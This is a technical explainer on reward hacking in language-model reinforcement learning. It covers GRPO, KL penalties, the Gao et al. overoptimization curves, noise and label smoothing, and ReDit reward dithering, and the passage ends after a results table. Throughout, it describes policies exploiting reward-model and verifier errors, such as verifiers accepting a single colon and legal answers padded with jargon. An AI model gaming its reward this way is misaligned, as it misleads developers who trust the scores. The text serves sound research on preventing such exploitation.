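# Reward noise and smoothing as remedies for overoptimization in language model reinforcement learning

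## How a policy comes to exploit its reward, and where noise can enter

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the kinds of response that earned high rewards. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so the reward comes from a stand-in, such as a second model's estimate or a checking program. Stand-ins have errors, and a model trained against one for a long time tends to find them and earn reward by exploiting them instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some proposed remedies make the reward random or smoother, or average several rewards. Whether they could work depends on how the training loop uses the reward.

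### The training loop

The field calls the model in training the policy. Mathematically it is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the loop. The policy takes a prompt from a dataset and writes one or more responses. A scoring function gives each response a reward. The algorithm converts the reward into an advantage $A$, meaning how much better than some baseline the response scored, and then moves the weights:

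$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The update doesn't take into account why a response scored well. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

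In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Like any learned model, it makes errors. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score when repeated.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which compares a final answer with an answer key or runs a program against tests, and returns 1 or 0. A verifier is often harder to exploit than a reward model, but it can still make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of these errors, describes string-matching checkers that may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and language models used as verifiers that approve a response consisting of a single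 colon.

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers may use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so an answer that meets criteria worth 7 points out of 10 earns 0.7.

### Advantages within a group

Much recent work computes the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a further large model to supply the baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward:

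$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to an algebra problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Conventions for the standard deviation differ, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by $G-1$ rather than $G$ gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

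Now suppose the second answer is wrong but the verifier accepts it. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, with mean and standard deviation both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The wrong answer gets as much reinforcement as the correct one, whose advantage has dropped from 1.73 to 1. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Reward errors do damage when they favour some behaviours over others. Adding 10 to every reward in the group changes no advantage, and neither does doubling them all, because the advantage calculation cancels both changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same observation about picking the best of several responses: a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant scores every response wrongly but does no harm, because it ranks them correctly.

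### The KL penalty

The standard brake on exploitation is a cost on how far the policy moves from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference model would rarely write. In RLHF with PPO, developers penalize this divergence by subtracting $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's from the reward at each token. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training loss, with $\beta = 0.04$ in the run that *DeepSeekMath* describes. Developers use the penalty because they expect a reward model to be most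 trustworthy on responses similar to those it learned from.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most earlier work on reward hacking relies on this penalty. But according to Lambert, many training recipes for reasoning models now turn it off, so more depends on the quality of the reward.

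### The rise and fall of the gold score

The reference measurement of how exploitation develops comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements cost too much to collect at the scale needed to track true quality throughout training, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded both the gold and proxy scores during training.

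The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked, and fell. The stretch after the peak is overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy (KL behaves like a squared distance, so its root is the natural unit), they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient above. The first term is the gain from optimizing something that resembles quality, and the second is the loss that builds up with distance. The gold score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The fit fails very close to the origin, where the formula has infinite slope.

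Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so they delayed the fall more than they sped up the rise. Policy size mattered little, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Still, it shows how a remedy can appear to reduce exploitation when it has only limited training.

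Why does the gold score fall, when it might simply level off? Gao and colleagues separate two mechanisms, both versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Take first a proxy equal to the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the gold reward to expect at proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

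$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so under this model more proxy reward always means more gold reward. (Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can behave worse.) The researchers explain an actual decline mainly by the other mechanism, in which optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and the reward model continues to score length highly well past the point where it helps. The error that causes the decline therefore consistently favors certain kinds of responses, and a policy can learn to produce them.

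More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number $M$ of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They selected or reweighted sampled responses by proxy score and did not train a policy. The peak gold gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ means raising $M$ to the fourth power, so starting from 600 comparisons would require about 130 billion. This is part of why remedies that need little extra data are attractive.

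Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Rubric Dropout*) have since found the same rise and fall with rubric rewards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) saw training reward climb while scores from a panel of stronger judges levelled off.

The initial rise is not guaranteed, however. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning under GRPO, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a penalty on it would have had very little effect. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger held-out set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

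### The hope, and the places to try it

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, an older problem in machine learning. A classifier with enough capacity will fit accidents of its training data, such as a mislabelled example or a background that happens to go with one class, and noise and smoothing are among the established ways to discourage this. Perhaps they would also keep a policy from fitting the accidents of a reward model. Yang and colleagues draw the parallel explicitly. Their method removes rubric criteria at random and is modelled on dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network so that no single unit becomes indispensable.

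Researchers disagree about how closely overoptimization parallels overfitting. Gao and colleagues support the parallel by treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Lambert stresses that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy really has improved at what the reward measures, even on new prompts, but the reward measures the wrong thing. Lambert also suspects that a strong optimizer is more likely to exploit a smooth reward function, which would count against smoothing. How well the parallel holds depends on what share of a reward's errors are accidents that would not recur with another sample of data or another reward model.

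Noise or smoothing can enter the loop at six points.

| Entry point | What changes |
|---|---|
| Score | Each response's reward gains a random number |
| Verdict | The verifier's 1 or 0 flips with some probability |
| Training labels | The preferences behind a reward model flip at random, or soften from 1 and 0 to, say, 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Set of models | Several reward models score each response, and the policy receives their average or the lowest |
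| Criteria | Only a random part of the rubric counts at each training step |
| Shape of the function | The score has bounds or coarse steps, or training favours regions where small changes barely move it |

Some experiments add noise in these places to study it as a defect rather than as a remedy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), for example, corrupts unit test results and treats the noise-free verifier as the best case. These experiments are still useful here because they show how noise affects learning.

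### Changing the mean or adding variance

Policy gradient methods maximize expected reward, and this gives a test that applies at every entry point. Imagine a policy with just two options for a prompt: an exploit, which it chooses with probability $p$, and honest work. Let their expected rewards be $r_e$ and $r_h$, and let a single weight $\theta$ control the choice through the usual logistic function. The policy's expected reward is $p\,r_e + (1-p)\,r_h$, and its gradient is

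$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_e - r_h)$$

Only the difference between the two averages decides which way the policy moves. The spread of the rewards around those averages does not appear.

Suppose an exploit always earns a reward of 1, while honest work averages 0.6 because some honest attempts fail. Adding or subtracting 0.5 with equal probability for each response leaves both averages unchanged. This zero-mean noise only adds variance. Flipping 20% of verdicts at random changes the averages to 0.8 and 0.56, which narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.24, but the exploit still scores higher. Now suppose the reward is instead the average of four reward models, and the exploit earns 1 from one of them and 0 from the others, while honest work averages 0.6 from each. The exploit's average falls to 0.25, so training favours honest work.

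Drawing one of those four models at random for each response would give the same averages as using all four, with more variance. A method that looks random can therefore work without the randomness contributing to its success. The question for each method is whether it lowers the expected reward of an exploit relative to honest work, or only makes both rewards noisier.

Variance still matters in a real run. Batches are finite, so noise doesn't fully average out, and GRPO divides by a standard deviation that noise inflates, which shrinks the informative part of the advantage. Both effects slow the policy's progress toward an exploit, but they also slow useful learning. A noisy run that shows less hacking after 500 steps may therefore just have changed the policy less. It is fairer to compare the noisy and noise-free runs at the same KL divergence from the initial policy, or to compare the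 highest gold score each one reaches.

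## What noise and smoothing do in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network trains on a fixed list of inputs, each paired with a target, such as a photograph and the name of what it shows. Researchers have added noise to the inputs, the targets and the network's own units, and the hope that noise might curb reward hacking comes from this work. These methods work in different ways, and some work just as well without the randomness.

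### Noise on the inputs

By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that a little random noise on each training input, drawn afresh every time the input came round, could improve a network's results on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out why. Take a function $f$ of one input $x$, a target $t$, and noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. For small noise,

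$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \xi f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 f''(x)$$

Put this into the squared loss $\tfrac12 (f(x+\xi)-t)^2$ and average over the noise. The terms with a single $\xi$ vanish, which leaves

$$\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2 + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\left[f'(x)^2 + (f(x)-t)\,f''(x)\right]$$

The term with the second derivative also drops out. The function that minimizes squared loss passes, at each $x$, almost exactly through the average of the targets there, so $f(x)-t$ averages to nearly zero. To order $\eta^2$, then, training on noisy inputs amounts to minimizing

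$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2\right] + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f'(x)^2\right]$$

The extra term penalizes steepness, which makes the fitted function smoother. Where $f$ is steep, a small shift in the input moves the output far from its target. With several inputs, the penalty adds up the squared slopes along all of them.

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that linear regression with noisy inputs is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights. This equivalence holds at any noise level. If the true slope is 2 and the inputs have variance 1, input noise of variance 0.25 reduces the fitted slope to 2/1.25, or 1.6. The noise weakens real relationships along with accidental ones, so it helps only when weakening the accidental ones reduces error by more than weakening the real ones increases it.

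Bishop points out that when the noise is small, one can get the same function without it by adding the steepness penalty directly to the loss and training on clean inputs. His companion report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), compares training with noise, early stopping, explicit penalties and the choice of network architecture, and recommends explicit penalties for most practical uses. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) also arrived at a penalty on first derivatives.

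Noise added to the inputs smooths the learned function because it passes through that function, so its effect depends on how steep the function is. A random number added to a reward doesn't pass through any function, so it is more like noise added to a training target.

### Noise on the targets

Add noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the target instead, independently of the input. The expected squared loss becomes

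$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 (f(x)-t-\varepsilon)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 (f(x)-t)^2\right] + \tfrac12\sigma^2$$

The extra term doesn't contain $f$, so the best function doesn't change. If the target is 3 and the noise turns it into 2 or 4 with equal probability, the best prediction is still 3. Bishop states the general rule that least squares fits the average target at each input, and that the noise averages out given enough data. Policy gradients likewise depend only on average rewards.

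This calculation concerns the function with the lowest expected loss, but a large network usually has many such functions. With more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit every target exactly and differ only on new inputs. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reaches one of them by repeatedly computing the gradient on a small batch of examples and taking a step. Zero-mean noise on the targets can affect which one it reaches.

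A model with only two weights shows how. Let the prediction be the product $ab$ and the target 1, so that the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both fit perfectly. If the current error is $e$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ (here the step size, no longer the input noise) changes the weights to $a-\eta e b$ and $b-\eta e a$. Squaring these and subtracting gives exactly

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2 e^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

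Without noise, a run that reaches (2, 0.5) has $e=0$ and stays there. Adding +1 or −1 to the target at random at every step keeps shrinking the imbalance between the weights until they are close to (1, 1), because the noise averages to zero but its square doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance takes about 7,000 steps to halve, while an error in the product halves in about 16.

The pair (1, 1) is the flattest of the perfect solutions, meaning that small changes to the weights alter the prediction least. The squared length of the prediction's gradient with respect to the weights is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared loss and networks of any smooth architecture. Among the solutions with zero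 training error, SGD with fresh label noise drifts toward those with a smaller value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i,\theta)\right\|^2$$

In the two-weight model this gains nothing, because both pairs make the same prediction. In larger models, solutions that agree on the training data can differ elsewhere. Blanc and colleagues had a model reconstruct a 100-by-100 matrix from 2,500 measurements, which was possible because the matrix had a simple structure (rank 5). Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Error on new measurements levelled off at a high value without the noise, but with it also fell to zero, though much later.

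The proof of Blanc and colleagues covers only a small neighbourhood of each solution, and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that the movement it guarantees is too small to change a network's predictions. They extended the result to long distances. In their version, SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of the training loss plus $\lambda$ times a sharpness penalty, where

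$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

and $B$ is the batch size. A batch ten times larger therefore makes the effect ten times weaker at the same learning rate. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for general networks by an approximate argument, with the strength of the effect proportional to the average squared gradient.

Damian and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. Ordinary SGD would not have changed either network, because the gradient on every batch was zero. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels at each step, the network that started at 76% matched the test accuracy of one trained from scratch with ordinary SGD, and the network that started at 48% came within a percentage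 point of it.

The noise is of limited use against reward hacking because it only selects among solutions that already fit the average targets. If some targets are consistently wrong, all of these solutions, including the flat ones, reproduce the error.

### Softened targets

The label flips in the CIFAR-10 experiment changed the average targets as well as adding variance, because a flip can only lower the target for the labelled class from 1 and raise the target for another class from 0. The flips were therefore not strictly zero-mean noise. Label smoothing changes the average targets in the same way without adding the variance.

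*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy et al., 2015) introduced label smoothing. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $\epsilon$, the labelled class gets a target of $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/K$ and every other class gets $\epsilon/K$. Replacing each label, with probability $\epsilon$, by one drawn uniformly from all the classes would give the same targets on average. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, a rate of 0.1 gives targets of 0.9001 and 0.0001.

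Label smoothing is meant to limit a classifier's confidence. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. With a target of exactly 1 for the correct class, the usual loss keeps falling as that class's logit rises further above the others, so no finite lead minimizes it. With the smoothed ImageNet targets, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\log(0.9001/0.0001)$, about 9.1, and rises beyond that. Smoothing reduced error on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives 0.1 as the typical smoothing rate for next-token prediction.

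In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019), label smoothing hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. Label smoothing more clearly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two fell from 0.150 to 0.024. Training without label smoothing and then rescaling the logits worked as well, reducing the gap to 0.021.

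Müller and colleagues found that smoothing also discarded information. It packed the network's internal representations of each class into tight clusters, so the logits no longer reflected which wrong classes an image resembled. This mattered when they trained a smaller student network to imitate a larger teacher on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with dropout (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

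Label smoothing can improve accuracy when some training labels are wrong, even though on average it is equivalent to adding more random label errors. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) compares it with a standard correction for known error rates. Smoothing adds a multiple of the average loss over all classes, whereas the correction subtracts one. With 20% of training labels replaced at random, smoothing at a rate of 0.2 raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.86% to 71.55%, but at a rate of 0.6 accuracy fell to 70.59%. Another correction method did better, at 73.35%.

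On CIFAR-100, smoothing helped because the network fit fewer of the wrong labels. Among mislabeled training images, the share assigned to their true class rose from 39.9% to 53.0%, and the share given the same wrong label fell from 17.9% to 8.3%. Lukasik and colleagues attribute this to shrinkage, in which smoothing holds down large logits and so makes individual wrong labels harder to memorize. Smoothing didn't improve calibration as it had with clean labels. The calibration gap barely changed at a rate of 0.1 and grew from 0.111 to 0.156 at 0.2.

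The benefit runs out as labels get worse. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, analysed two-class problems in which each label is wrong with probability $e$. If $r^*$ is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, the best rate for the noisy ones is

$$r = \frac{r^*-2e}{1-2e}$$

With $r^*=0.1$, this rate is zero at 5% noise and −0.5 at 20%. A negative rate sharpens the targets, here to 1.25 and −0.25. Random errors have already softened the average label, so smoothing it further softens it too much. The formula describes expected loss and leaves out memorization of a finite dataset, which is probably part of why Lukasik and colleagues still saw gains at 20% noise. *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020) proposes smoothing labels early in training, when it can speed convergence, and using ordinary labels afterwards.

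Softening a training signal keeps the same answer ranked highest. Lukasik and colleagues show that smoothing shrinks the differences between class probabilities but keeps their order, so the most probable class stays the most probable. In the earlier example, randomly flipping a verifier's verdicts likewise narrowed the exploit's lead without removing it. Developers also soften the preference labels used to train reward models, which record only which of two responses was preferred.

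### Dropout

Dropout adds noise inside the network. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) randomly switched off units for each training example, typically half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs. After training, they restored every unit and scaled down the weights to keep the average signal the same.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that units in an ordinary network adapt to one another. One unit can learn to correct another's mistakes in a way that works on the training data but fails on new data. When dropout may remove any unit at any step, no unit can depend on any particular other unit, and each has to be useful in many combinations. The researchers compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

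A linear model makes the incentive explicit. Suppose the prediction is $\sum_j w_j x_j$, and training keeps each input with probability $q$ and divides the survivors by $q$, which leaves the average prediction unchanged. The variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2$$

and half of this is added to the expected squared loss. Say two inputs are both equal to 1, the target is 1, and $q$ is 0.5. Putting all the weight on one input gives a variance of 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. Training therefore spreads the weight. The noise becomes a penalty because squared loss is curved and because the variance depends on the weights. Noise on a target enters the same curved loss, but its variance doesn't depend on the weights, so it adds only a constant.

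Dropout cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 43.48% to 37.20%. The gain was smaller on a set of newswire articles, where the error fell from 31.05% to 29.62%. Srivastava and colleagues also found that, in a network trained to reproduce handwritten digits, individual units trained with dropout responded to edges, strokes and spots, while those trained without it showed no recognizable pattern.

Dropout didn't help at all with 100 or 500 training digits, since the network could memorize so few examples despite the noise. The gain grew with more data, then declined as there was less overfitting left to prevent. The argument about partners also doesn't apply to a misleading feature that predicts the target on its own throughout the data. In the linear model, dropout would shrink that feature's weight without removing it. Yang and colleagues' dropout of rubric criteria may have the same limitation.

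### Many wrong labels for each right one

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) provides perhaps the most striking evidence that training can withstand bad feedback. Earlier studies had usually corrupted some of a dataset's labels, which adds wrong labels and removes right ones at the same time. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correctly labelled images, added copies with labels drawn uniformly at random, and tested on clean data.

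| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

In the MNIST case, about 11 labels in 101 were right, because a random label is correct a tenth of the time. The correct class therefore had 10.9% of the labels for a typical image and each wrong class had 9.9%, and this margin of one percentage point was enough for the network to learn.

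Rolnick and colleagues explain this by what happens within a batch. The gradients from random wrong labels point in many different directions and roughly cancel, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels point the same way and add up. More noise therefore shrinks the useful part of the gradient without changing its direction. To check this, they replaced the noisy labels with their exact average, as if the batch were infinitely large, and accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. When batches were finite, larger ones were more robust to noise, and noisier data needed lower learning rates.

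Label noise also increased the amount of clean data the network needed. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. For a given amount of data, clean labels were always better.

The errors need not be uniform. In another experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues skewed the wrong labels toward particular classes, including those the network most easily confused with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved a matching limit for uniform errors. Given unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the probability of a wrong label is below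 $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. At that limit, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, the correct label stops being the most common.

The condition has to hold for each kind of image, not just on average. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the true class but not on the image itself, and they stress that they studied random noise rather than errors chosen by an adversary. If every photograph with a watermark were labeled "dog", then "dog" would be the most common label among those photographs, and a network would learn to call watermarked pictures dogs. This would happen even if such photographs made up only 1% of the dataset.

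### When the policy chooses the data

On a fixed dataset, that mistake would stay at 1% of the images because training can't make watermarks more common. Bishop's derivation has the same limit, since its loss and steepness penalty are both averages over the training inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in the data.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's responses take the place of the inputs, and the policy sets their frequencies. Its expected reward for a prompt $x$ is

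$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

and training raises this by changing $\pi_\theta$, which means changing how often each response occurs. A rare error that pays well doesn't stay rare. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of an exploit over honest work by $e^{(r_e-r_h)/\beta}$. Take the rewards from the earlier example, 1 for the exploit and 0.6 for honest work, and let $\beta$ be 0.04. The multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An exploit that the reference model produces once in 10,000 responses would make up about 69% of the best policy's output.

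Zero-mean noise on the reward wouldn't change that figure, because the gap between the average rewards would still be 0.4. The noise also doesn't add a penalty like dropout's, because variance creates such a penalty only when the objective is curved, and expected reward is linear in the reward.

Smoothing the reward model by adding noise to its training inputs would make it less steep around the responses in its training data, but Bishop's penalty has almost no effect where that data is sparse. According to Gao and colleagues, optimization moves the policy into those regions.

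The cancellation that Rolnick and colleagues describe can fail for a similar reason. Wrong labels cancelled in their experiments because they pushed the model in different directions, but rewards for the same exploit all push it in one direction, and each update makes the exploit more common in the next batch. The resulting errors resemble adversarial noise, even if nobody intends them.

Errors that are independent of the response should still cancel. If a verifier is wrong 20% of the time regardless of the response, the policy can't learn a feature that triggers the errors. Such errors may even do less harm in reinforcement learning than in classification. A large network can memorize a wrong label in a fixed dataset because it sees the same label on every pass, but a policy keeps generating new responses, so a chance error on one of them seldom recurs.

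## Adding random noise to each reward score

The simplest way to add noise to training is to add a random number to each score before the algorithm uses it. The noisy score is $\tilde r_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and doesn't depend on the response. On average, this noise doesn't change a plain policy gradient update. In some groups, however, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation turns even tiny noise into full-sized updates.

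### Why the average update stays the same

From $N$ responses to a prompt, the algorithm estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i+\varepsilon_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The noise adds $\varepsilon_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ to the update for each response. Because the noise is independent of the response, the average of this product is the product of the two averages. The average of $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, and so is the average of the gradient term, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and their changes cancel. Noise with a nonzero mean would therefore also leave the average update unchanged, as long as it didn't depend on the response.

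The noise does add variance to the estimate, in the amount

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right\|^2$$

The earlier policy had two options, an exploit that earns 1 and honest work that averages 0.6. If the exploit makes up 10% of the 1,024 responses in a batch and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the gradient toward the exploit averages 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.036, with or without noise. The noise adds random error to this gradient with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{0.09/1024}$, about 0.005, so even a single batch almost always favors the exploit. Over 100 batches, the total gradient toward the exploit grows by a factor of 100, while the standard deviation of the total error grows only by a factor of 10.

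Adding random noise to each reward score leaves an exploit's expected reward advantage unchanged. The noise also adds random changes to the weights at each update, so the model drifts away from the reference model in directions unrelated to quality.

### What group standardization does to the noise

Noise inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Let $s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of the true scores in a group. In a large group, the noisy scores have a spread of $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and averaging over the noise gives

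$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde A_i] \approx \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} = A_i \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The true signal shrinks by the last factor, which depends heavily on how far apart the scores were to begin with. For $\sigma = 0.1$:

| Spread of true scores, $s$ | Signal kept | Share of the advantages' variance that is noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 50% |
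| 0.02 | 20% | 96% |

The formula is roughly accurate even for small groups. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so noise changes them only when it reverses the order of the scores. If the two scores are 0.04 apart (a spread of 0.02), Gaussian noise reduces the average signal to 22% of its original size.

This damping has some appeal because, without noise, GRPO gives two answers that score 0.50 and 0.54 the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1, so a trivial difference affects learning as much as a large one. Noise shrinks the advantages of the first pair and barely changes those of the second. But it shrinks all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so an exploit stays ahead of honest answers to the same prompt. Noise only shifts influence from prompts whose scores are close to prompts whose scores are far apart. That could help against a reward model that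 gives a small bonus to some stock phrase, but not against an exploit that turns a verifier's 0 into a 1.

Dividing $r_i-\bar r$ by $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ produces the same average damping without random noise. This avoids the extra variance from the noise, which makes up 96% of the total variance at a spread of 0.02. If $\sigma$ is much larger than the spread of every group, the average advantage approaches $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$. Apart from the constant, this is the advantage used in Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi note is a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation.

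The two methods do differ when all scores in a group are equal. GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, and so does the version with $\sigma^2$ in the denominator. But if noise is added to the scores, the standardized advantages consist entirely of noise. Suppose all four answers to a problem are right and earn 1, and the noise is +0.03, −0.01, 0 and −0.02. The advantages are then +1.60, −0.53, 0 and −1.07. GRPO pushes down the fourth correct answer harder than it pushed down each wrong answer in the earlier algebra example. Making the noise ten times smaller would change almost nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up.

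### ReDit

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of noise to verifiable rewards, where a rule scores each response. It adds an independent Gaussian or uniform random number to each score before GRPO computes the advantages. The name is short for "reward dithering", after the engineering practice of adding noise to a signal before rounding it.

The method is meant to stabilize training. Wei and colleagues observed that GRPO's gradient nearly vanished when most groups had identical rewards, and spiked at other times. With four responses per prompt, as in their experiments, a model that answers 85% of questions correctly gets identical rewards in at least 52% of groups. They weren't trying to prevent reward hacking. They call the rule-based reward "perfect" and assume that a policy can't exploit it, so their experiments measure only accuracy.

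After 9,000 training steps, the better of the two noise types gave these results on models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ReDit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 84.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 39.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% |
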